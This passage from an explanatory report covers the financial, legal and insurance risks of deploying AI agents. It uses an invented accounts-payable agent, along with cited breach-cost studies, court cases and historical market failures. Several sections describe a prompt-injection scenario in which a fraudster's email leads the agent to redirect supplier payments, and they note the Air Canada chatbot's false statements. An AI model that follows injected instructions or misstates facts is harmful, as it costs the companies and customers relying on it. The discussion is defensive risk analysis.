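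The median also depends on which years are included. The Cyentia Institute found that it rose from about $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, so the ten-year median is far below the 2024 median.

The same study provides a rough check on the chance of a severe loss. A typical company had about a 9.3% chance of at least one publicly reported incident in a year, from any cause and of any size. The invented 2% chance for one agent is more than a fifth of that 9.3%, and it is for a loss about eight times the ten-year median. A real company that arrived at 2% should be able to explain why this agent is so exposed.

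### Breach-cost averages and unapproved use

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.99 million per breach, based on 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. This figure, from IBM's annual breach-cost report, is the one boards are most likely to have heard. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it.

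An average breach in that study would rank among roughly the costliest 2.5% of Verizon's claims, which had a median of $83,000. The two studies cover different victims and different costs. For example, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists lost business as one of the two largest categories of cost, while the insurance data include only what a policy covers. Neither figure is wrong, but a security leader who combined the average from one study with the frequency from the other would get a meaningless result.

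The latest reported cost of a breach involving unapproved AI use is $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million a year earlier, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. Security incidents involving unapproved use rose from 20% to 43%. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so 43% is not the chance that an ordinary company will have such an incident.

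The $5.39 million is the whole cost of breaches in which unapproved tools played some part, not the cost added by those tools. It is $400,000 above the average for all breaches, but the companies involved may have been larger or more careless in other ways. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) gave a figure for the added cost, $670,000 at organisations with a high level of unapproved use. Because that is a different measure, comparing it with this year's $5.39 million would not show whether the problem has become more expensive.

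IBM reports that breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million. This figure has two limits as an input for the accounts-payable agent. It comes from a small sample, since only about one in five of the 602 organisations (roughly 125) had any AI-related breach, and only some of those breaches involved prompt injection. It also includes the investigation and lost business that follow a data breach, whereas a fraudster who redirects one invoice may cost the company little more than the amount of the invoice.

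ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) lists further limits from the study's methodology. The researchers did not draw a statistical sample, so they could not calculate a margin of error for the averages. They extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and they did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did.

The study also cannot show what caused the differences in cost. Organisations that used security AI and automation extensively averaged $4 million per breach, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. A security leader should not count that $1.93 million gap as the saving from buying such tools, because well-run security departments may both buy them and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

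### How doubling one input changes the answer

Every input is uncertain, so the security leader should vary one at a time and see how the result changes. The table shows this for the accounts-payable agent.

| Input doubled | Expected loss, no control | Net benefit, no control | Expected loss, with control | Net benefit, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $124,000 | $176,000 | $31,000 | $229,000 |
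| Success rate or cost of routine fraud | $148,000 | $152,000 | $37,000 | $223,000 |
| Chance or size of the severe loss | $224,000 | $76,000 | $56,000 | $204,000 |
| Number of attacks, if they cause both kinds of loss | $248,000 | $52,000 | $62,000 | $198,000 |

Doubling the routine fraud inputs changes little, but doubling the chance of a severe loss removes more than half of the net benefit without the control and raises the five-year chance of such a loss from 9.6% to 18.5%. The chance of a severe loss is also the input with the least evidence. The team should improve that estimate before refining the one for routine fraud, perhaps by working out how many supplier records the agent could change in one night.

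The last row shows an easily missed mistake. The example treats the two kinds of loss separately, but both could begin with the same malicious emails. If so, more emails would increase both, and an analyst who doubled only the routine losses would understate the damage by $100,000 a year.

The control is worth buying in every row, provided it works against the severe loss. If it stopped only routine fraud, it would cost $40,000 and save $18,000. To pay for itself, it must also lower the yearly chance of the severe loss from 2% to about 1.56% or less. The board therefore only needs to know whether the control can do that, which is easier to establish than whether it achieves exactly 0.5%.

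A similar calculation shows that, without the control, the agent's net benefit falls to zero when the yearly chance of the severe loss reaches about 5.5%. The estimated savings need as much scrutiny as the estimated losses. If the agent saves only $150,000, the net benefit is $26,000 without the control and $79,000 with it.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics object that this method produces guesses that look like measurements. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article for risk managers at banks, reports the complaint that FAIR's results are "still guesswork". The objection is a serious one for agents, because somebody has to choose the 2% chance of a severe loss, and a team that wants approval can choose 1%. When the board sees the result, $124,000, it can't tell from the number how weak the estimates behind it are. Running 10,000 simulations doesn't help, because every run relies on the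 team's same assumptions.

Defenders reply that many companies instead rate risks red, amber or green, or plot them on a grid of likelihood and impact, and that these methods contain the same guesses in a form nobody can check. In ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*, the Swiss telecoms company's security team complained that "red" and "high" had no clear meaning. One director may take red to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance, so they can agree on the rating without noticing that they disagree about the risk. Colours also can't show whether moving a risk from red to amber is worth $40,000.

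O'Reilly's *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter from a book on measuring cybersecurity risk, notes that some experts who doubt they can estimate a probability are willing to rate a likelihood as "medium" or "2". The rating requires the same judgement about how likely the event is, but it doesn't commit the expert to anything that could turn out to be wrong.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for numbers. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that it will rise "significantly", which would fit almost any outcome. A companion report on attackers' use of AI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), argues that published estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree, but it advises against using its exact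 figures for decisions at this stage.

That is a sensible way to treat an agent's expected loss too. The defenders are right that ranges expose assumptions, but only if the board sees the inputs as well as the total. Comparisons between options are also more robust than the totals. In the table above, the net benefit without the control varies from $52,000 to $176,000, but buying the control is the better choice in every case, so a security leader can defend it without a precise estimate of the expected loss.

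### How accurate are the people who estimate?

Security professionals can give very different risk estimates for the same case. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023), in *Bias and noise in security risk assessments*, asked professionals to imagine running security at a pharmaceutical company and to estimate the chance that someone would successfully steal its intellectual property in the coming year. The 90 people who read the short version gave answers from 0% to 100%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 32.5% to 80%. Some of the spread may come from people picturing different companies, because the description was so brief. Nobody knows the right answer, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

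The study also found that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. Another 87 people read a version that specified the attackers, their target and their method. Their average estimate was 69.6%, compared with 57.1% for the general version, even though theft by one group using one method cannot be more likely than theft by anyone using any method. A second case, on ransomware for the cybersecurity professionals and drug smuggling for those in physical security, showed no significant difference, so the effect isn't consistent. Still, estimators using FAIR work from specific scenarios, and a vivid description of a fraudster's email may lead them to overestimate the chance of fraud. They can guard against this by first estimating the chance of any fraudulent supplier payment, and then the share that would involve the agent.

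Ranges help less than they should because people make them too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, it typically contains the true value only about half the time. IT professionals were about as overconfident as students, even though the experiment included questions about the IT industry. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that is right half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90% of the time.

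*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the largest of these tests, which covered more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. The officials were answering survey questions quickly, and careful analysis may produce better judgements. The article also cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

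None of these studies compares a company's FAIR estimates with its later losses, so FAIR's accuracy as a forecast remains unproven. The evidence shows only that it makes assumptions visible. A company can reduce the known problems with little effort. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. A security leader could do the same with three or four people from security, finance and internal audit, as long as each writes down a range before hearing the others.

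The company should also keep its estimates and compare them with what happens. Within a year it will know how many malicious invoices arrived and how much the routine frauds cost. It may never learn whether the yearly chance of a $5 million loss was 2% or 0.5%, but if the routine figures keep falling outside the ranges someone estimated, that person should widen their ranges for the severe loss too.

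### What belongs in a one-page board report

A board report should begin with the decision and include only the figures relevant to it. The version below uses the invented example and rounds the numbers, because exact dollar amounts would suggest more precision than anyone has.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the agent keep paying suppliers, and spend $40,000 a year on holding payments to changed bank accounts |
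| Scenario and owner | A fraudster's email redirects supplier payments; the finance director owns the risk |
| Expected loss | About $30,000 a year with the hold, $125,000 without it |
| Severe loss | 0.5% chance each year of losing $5 million, or 2.5% over five years; 2% and about 10% without the hold |
| Risk appetite | At most a 1% chance each year of losing over $1 million; the agent meets this only with the hold |
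| Net benefit | About $230,000 a year with the hold, $175,000 without it |
| Weakest input | The chance of the severe loss, which rests on the team's judgement; if it is twice as high, the net benefit with the hold is about $205,000 and the agent only just meets the limit |
| Reasons to reconsider | A test attack gets past the hold, the supplier changes the model, or finance wants to raise the payment limit |

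If the team used ranges and a simulation, the expected loss should also be a range. Any figure from a vendor should be labelled with the vendor's name and what it sells. IBM's $4.99 million average belongs on the page only if the scenario is the kind of data breach it describes. A count of technical vulnerabilities doesn't belong there, because directors can't weigh it against $300,000 in savings.

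From the second year, the report should also show the previous year's estimates beside the actual figures. If the team expected 20 malicious invoices and the company received 90, the board should know that before it relies on the next estimate.

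## Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

The company that deploys the agent usually pays first, even when the fault lies in software it bought. It may recover some of the money from the agent's vendor, the developer of the underlying model, or an insurer, but contracts limit what each owes.

In the routine fraud from the previous section, the accounts-payable agent sends a supplier's $60,000 to a fraudster. Paying the wrong person doesn't normally settle a debt, so the company still owes the supplier $60,000. The supplier has no contract with the agent's vendor and may not know that an agent was involved, so it will ask the company for the money. The company has a better argument against paying again if the fraudster used the supplier's hacked mailbox, because some US courts have put such losses on whoever was best placed to prevent them.

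### Why the deployer answers to its customers

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could fly first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to a page linked from that answer, he could not apply after flying. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

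The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another.

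Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The sum is small because it covers one passenger's overpayment. If a chatbot gave 10,000 passengers the same wrong answer and each lost the same amount, the damages would be about C$6.5 million.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't decide whether well-drafted contract terms would protect a deployer, because Air Canada said that its terms protected it but never produced them.

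Later authorities have reached similar conclusions. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check for themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In England, a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July that a business can't escape responsibility for false information on the grounds that a chatbot produced it. Its statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

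### What courts have decided about agents that act

These cases concern false statements, but an agent can also place an order, send money or enter another company's website. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that few US laws or rulings mention agents explicitly. Older law still covers much of what agents do. Under a federal statute from 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

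Whether an agent's act counts as the company's can depend on what the other side reasonably believed. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes the authority a company actually gives from the authority it appears to give. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent never to spend more than $10,000, but lets it negotiate from the company's email address without telling suppliers about the limit. A supplier who agrees to a $30,000 order may be able to hold the company to it. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is therefore weak protection, both legally and as a security measure.

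California barred another defence in 2025. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else's carelessness.

The most prominent appeal ruling on an agent that acts came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws over Perplexity's browser agent, which shops on Amazon through customers' own accounts. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed this on 4 August, reasoning that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the agent's design.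 The agent's traffic ran through the user's computer, and the result might differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The ruling is also preliminary and leaves open claims for breach of Amazon's terms of service.

By that reasoning, the user is the one who enters the site, so a company that sends such an agent into a supplier's portal may itself be responsible for the visit. The court was considering shoppers, though, and didn't decide that point.

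Vendors can sometimes face legal claims over their AI tools. In a case against Workday, which sells personnel software, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company's AI screening tool acted as the employer's agent, PYMNTS reports. The court did not decide whether the claims were true. None of these rulings establishes who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes responsibility for agents' actions in the United States as unsettled.

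### What the vendor and the model developer owe

Once the company has paid its supplier, it can try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in its discussion of the English statement that the contract between the company and the vendor usually determines how they share the loss. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees.

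If the accounts-payable agent costs $48,000 a year, such a cap would cover most of the $60,000 fraud but less than 1% of the $5 million severe loss. The cap is only a maximum, and to recover anything the company must first show that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard if the vendor never promised that the agent would resist prompt injection. Software contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales, so the company would probably bear the cost of a damaged reputation.

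A company that buys a finished agent often has no contract with the developer of the underlying model, so it would have to sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law. The UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee. Fraudulent invoices are foreseeable in 2026, but the developer can argue that it didn't choose to connect the model to a bank account. If the company builds its own agent directly on a developer's model, the developer is its vendor, and their contract applies.

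The company has the most leverage over the vendor before it signs the contract. Goryachev reports that legal and procurement teams now demand a way to shut the agent off, records of its actions and advance notice of model changes. The records matter for recovering a loss, because without them the company can't show whether the vendor's software or its own settings caused it. A large customer can also ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for named events, such as a payment above a limit that the vendor's product was supposed to enforce.

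### How insurers treat agents in 2026

Most insurance for agents is unintended. An older policy that never mentions AI may still cover a loss that an agent causes, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. The estimate can only be rough, because the paper also reports that many insurers don't ask about AI and have no data on it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in seeing dedicated policies replace silent cover.

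Which policy might respond depends on the kind of loss.

| Existing policy | Agent loss it might cover | What insurers are changing |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damaged property, libel | Optional standard exclusions since January 2026 |
| Cyber | Data breach, interrupted business, some redirected payments | Some add AI cover, often with a lower limit |
| Errors and omissions (professional liability) | A client's loss from faulty work or software | Some exclude AI entirely |
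| Directors and officers | Claims that executives misled investors about AI | Some exclude AI entirely |

The standard exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms many US insurers use. One of them, *Exclusion* (ISO, 2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, when the injury arises out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model fits this definition, even if its job is to pay invoices. A broader form, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints in full, also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. If an agent running a building's heating let the pipes freeze and flooded the shop next door, that form would probably leave the company without cover for the damage.

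Neither form affects the $60,000 fraud, because general liability insurance doesn't normally pay for stolen money. The company would turn to its cyber or crime policy. The insurance claims that Verizon studied include redirected payments, but presumably clerks sent most of that money rather than agents. If the company's policy covers payments that an employee was tricked into making, the company should ask before deploying the agent whether the policy also covers payments that an agent was tricked into making.

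Some insurers have gone further than ISO. The insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton has used wording that excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI. W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. The exclusion applies to a company's own policies and procedures on AI as well as to AI output, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

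Nobody yet knows how many policies contain such wording. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers filed, but insurers may not use every approved form. Alana McMullin, a defense lawyer in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly, though some may prefer to charge extra for the risk. No leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the exclusions.

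The third possibility is a dedicated AI policy. Trout and colleagues describe policies with limits of up to $50 million that cover failures such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement, but they call these products expensive, in short supply and often narrow. They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. This makes sense for insurers because three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Buyers should check for this exclusion because it could leave them uninsured for the failure they are least able to prevent.

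### How an insurer might price an agent

Trout and colleagues first calculate an expected loss by multiplying the cost of an incident (severity), the chance of one per unit of the agent's work (probability) and the amount of work (usage). This resembles the company's own expected-loss calculation, but separates how much the agent does from how often it fails. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers claiming at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

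The invented figures below price the accounts-payable agent for routine fraud only.

| Step | Invented value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × probability × usage | $60,000 × 1 in 50,000 × 20,000 invoices | $24,000 |
| System: pays without asking a person | × 1.25 | $30,000 |
| Industry | × 1.1 | $33,000 |
| Many customers claiming at once | × 1.2 | $39,600 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $44,000 |

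If the company sends twice as many invoices through the agent, the premium doubles to $88,000. The payment hold from the previous section cuts successful fraud to a quarter of its earlier level, so at the original volume it would lower the premium to $11,000 if the insurer were convinced that the hold works. A real insurer would also charge for its running costs.

Insurers normally estimate the probability and severity of losses from past claims. For agents, those estimates go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then, the insured company may have a new model, new safeguards and an agent doing a different job.

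AI incidents may also be becoming less likely but more severe. Trout's company built one index of publicly known AI incidents and another of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year while the use index grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Incident catalogues lack data on use, and this is a rare attempt to supply it. But the indexes mix many kinds of AI and harm, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly as companies give AI more consequential work. An insurer using claims from 2024 could therefore overestimate how often agents fail and underestimate what a failure costs.

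Their remedy is to test the customer's own agent. Tests under normal conditions estimate how often it fails, and deliberate attacks show how much damage it can do. For an agent with unusual permissions, these results are better than an industry average, though they depend on which situations the testers thought to include.

### Reading a quote, an exclusion or a refusal

Insurance quotes are most useful when the buyer asks for two, one with a control in place and one without it. The difference in price reflects how much the insurer thinks the control is worth. If the payment hold barely changes the premium, the insurer either doubts that the hold works or doesn't price in that much detail, and a broker can find out which. Insurers also charge for their own uncertainty, so a premium well above the company's expected loss doesn't prove that the company's estimate was too low.

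A low insurance quote is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an underwriter who hasn't asked what the agent can do can't have priced that risk. Underwriters may also overestimate their customers' controls. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents, though the two surveys covered different groups and used different questions.

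An insurer's application form can be more useful than the price it quotes. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an agent recommends actions or executes them, how closely people supervise it, and whether the staff in charge know the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three powers, but the accounts-payable agent has all three: reading untrusted material, seeing confidential data, and communicating externally or making important changes.

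An exclusion reveals little about any particular agent, since an insurer may add the same form to every policy it renews. It does suggest that the older policy might have covered the excluded losses. Crawford (2026), who works in insurance coverage law, calls new exclusions a strong indicator that insurers know existing policies provide this cover in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*. Insurers can answer that they are only clarifying what they originally intended. PropertyCasualty360's analysis supports both sides. It describes the ISO forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never written with this risk in mind, but concludes that adding one will generally reduce cover. A company that receives such a form at renewal should therefore check whether it still needs to report any incident from the expiring policy period to the insurer.

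When an insurer refuses to cover an agent, the security leader needs to know why. The insurer may have found a serious weakness, or it may already insure too many companies that depend on the same model. If two insurers refuse because the agent can change bank details without a check, the security leader learns about a specific risk in the agent, whereas if they don't insure agents at all, the company learns only that it must bear any loss itself.

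### Can the security leader be personally liable?

In a 2026 survey of 600 CISOs by Trellix, which sells security products, 69% worried about their own liability and 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that 95% of the companies had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, counting any link, however minor. Two US cases are a better guide than CISOs' worries to what creates personal liability.

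The first case followed the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach its customers. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its security. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case, including the argument that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls, but let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a statement on the company's website. The statement allegedly described password and access controls that SolarWinds didn't follow. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, so no court found Brown liable.

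Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, fared worse. In November 2016 he learned that hackers had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

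In the US cases against Sullivan and Brown, the greatest personal danger came from allegedly misleading other people about security. Prosecutors didn't charge Sullivan with failing to stop the hackers, and the claims against Brown that lasted longest concerned what SolarWinds had told the public. A security leader can still lose the job for failing to prevent a breach, and other countries' rules, such as Britain's regime for senior managers in finance, may be stricter.

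A company that uses agents can easily mislead people by accident. It may tell customers that a person approves every payment, which may be true until the finance department lets an agent pay small invoices without approval. The security leader should be consulted on such statements and review them whenever an agent's authority changes. After an incident, the company should be just as careful about what it tells regulators, insurers and customers, particularly if its first account is based on the agent's own report.

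Security leaders should also check their own insurance. Directors' and officers' policies don't always cover a CISO, because a CISO may not count as a company officer. Even if a policy does cover the CISO, an exclusion as broad as Berkley's could remove cover for claims about the company's AI procedures, which the CISO may well have written.

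## How did incidents and regulation change earlier technologies?

Companies have often adopted a technology before anyone settled the rules for it. Automated share trading, payment cards, large customer databases and cloud computing all spread this way, and regulators, business partners or accidents later changed how companies used them.

Political scientists call an incident that pushes an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it so researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out the narrower definition. The event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that harm is possible. The harm must be concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time.

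Such an event only creates an opportunity to change the law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because opposing groups compete to define the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event is rarely enough, and that change more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. Even when a law passes, it may only give existing programmes more money. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

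The PocketOS deletion was sudden and public, but it harmed the customers of one small company. Railway changed its product in response, but no law followed. The rising count of agent incidents is closer to what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic that shows a problem changing. Indicators often don't get attention without an event that dramatises the problem.

### Automated trading and the flash crash

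By one estimate, high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, made up more than half of US share trading by 2009. Some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's own systems. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not see them until after the trade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an industry estimate that trading without any prior checks made up 38% of daily volume. A broker who wrote to the SEC estimated 10% to 38%.

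There were several warnings. In September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker using Southwest's market access far exceeded its credit limit. The SEC also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

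In January 2010, the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers to check orders before they reached the market. In the flash crash on 6 May that year, US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

Regulators traced the crash to an investor's program for selling E-Minis, contracts that let traders bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, put the sale at 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion and stressed that markets were already nervous about Europe's debts. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. Trading volume then rose, and the program responded by sending more sell orders (CNNMoney, 2010). Heavy volume is normally a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon buyers were disappearing.

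The disruption spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price.

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost as proposed. According to the trade publication Markets Media, the flash crash of May 2010 sped up work that was already under way. The rule would not have stopped the sale that regulators blamed for the crash. That sale was of E-Minis, which are futures that another regulator oversees, and the rule covers only securities. The SEC responded more directly in June 2010, when it approved a trial of automatic pauses in trading a share after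 a sharp price move. In May 2012 it approved a successor, "limit up-limit down", which, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, prevents trades when a share's price moves too far too suddenly.

The market access rule requires a broker to set credit and capital limits and to block orders that would exceed them or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. Most requirements took effect in July 2011 and the rest that November.

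### How Knight Capital lost $460 million with the rule in force

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, old code in SMARS lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

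| When | What happened | What could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers | Deleting the code |
| 2005 | Programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete | Retesting Power Peg after the change |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers; the new code reused the switch that had once started Power Peg | A second person checking the servers |
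| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating these emails as alerts |
| From 9:30 a.m. | Orders reaching the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because the counter no longer stopped it | Comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| During the failure | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too | A written rule on when to disconnect the router |

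While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion of short positions, meaning shares it had sold and would have to buy back. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. The unwanted shares also collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its monitoring screen showed the growing positions without the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember the limits. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

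Knight had reviewed its controls against the new rule and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that the review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the company had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders. Its chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required him to certify that the controls complied.

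Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The loss was nearly 40 times the penalty, and by July 2013 Knight had merged with a competitor. A company can make the same mistake with an accounts-payable agent if it records that a payment limit exists but never tests it with a payment above the limit.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the rule's final set of checks, introduced in November 2011, slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on extreme speed. Firms offering to buy and sell shares had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so faster traders had fewer chances to profit from outdated prices. Trading costs fell for everyone else. These findings concern ordinary trading and don't show whether faulty programs became less common.

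Compliance remains uneven. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million, less than a fifth of Knight's loss. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists firms that lacked reasonable limits or couldn't justify the ones they had set. Some relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, and a company that buys a finished agent could easily make the same mistake.

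### Payment cards and the 2015 liability shift

For decades, US payment cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe. The details never changed, so a thief could copy them onto a blank card and use it in a shop. A chip card creates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. Much of Europe had moved to chips by the mid-2000s, but US merchants and banks were slow to follow because neither side's spending would be useful until the other had spent money too.

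Thieves had already shown the weakness of the American card system. The retailer TJX disclosed in 2007 that thieves had stolen data on more than 45 million cards, and the payment processor Heartland disclosed an even larger theft in 2009. In August 2011, Visa announced that from October 2015 it would change who paid for counterfeit fraud in US shops, and the other large card networks made similar plans.

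The Target breach happened between these two dates, during the Christmas shopping season of 2013. Criminals used malware on the retailer's tills to steal data on about 40 million cards. They also took contact details for as many as 70 million people. Congress held hearings but passed no law requiring chips. Target brought forward its own chip programme, at a cost of about $100 million, and the card networks kept to their date.

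The networks could act without a law because merchants and banks had to accept their rules to handle their cards. Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a chip card and spends $500 in a shop. Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. After that, the shop could still use a terminal that couldn't read chips, but it would bear the loss itself. The networks eventually gave petrol stations until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps.

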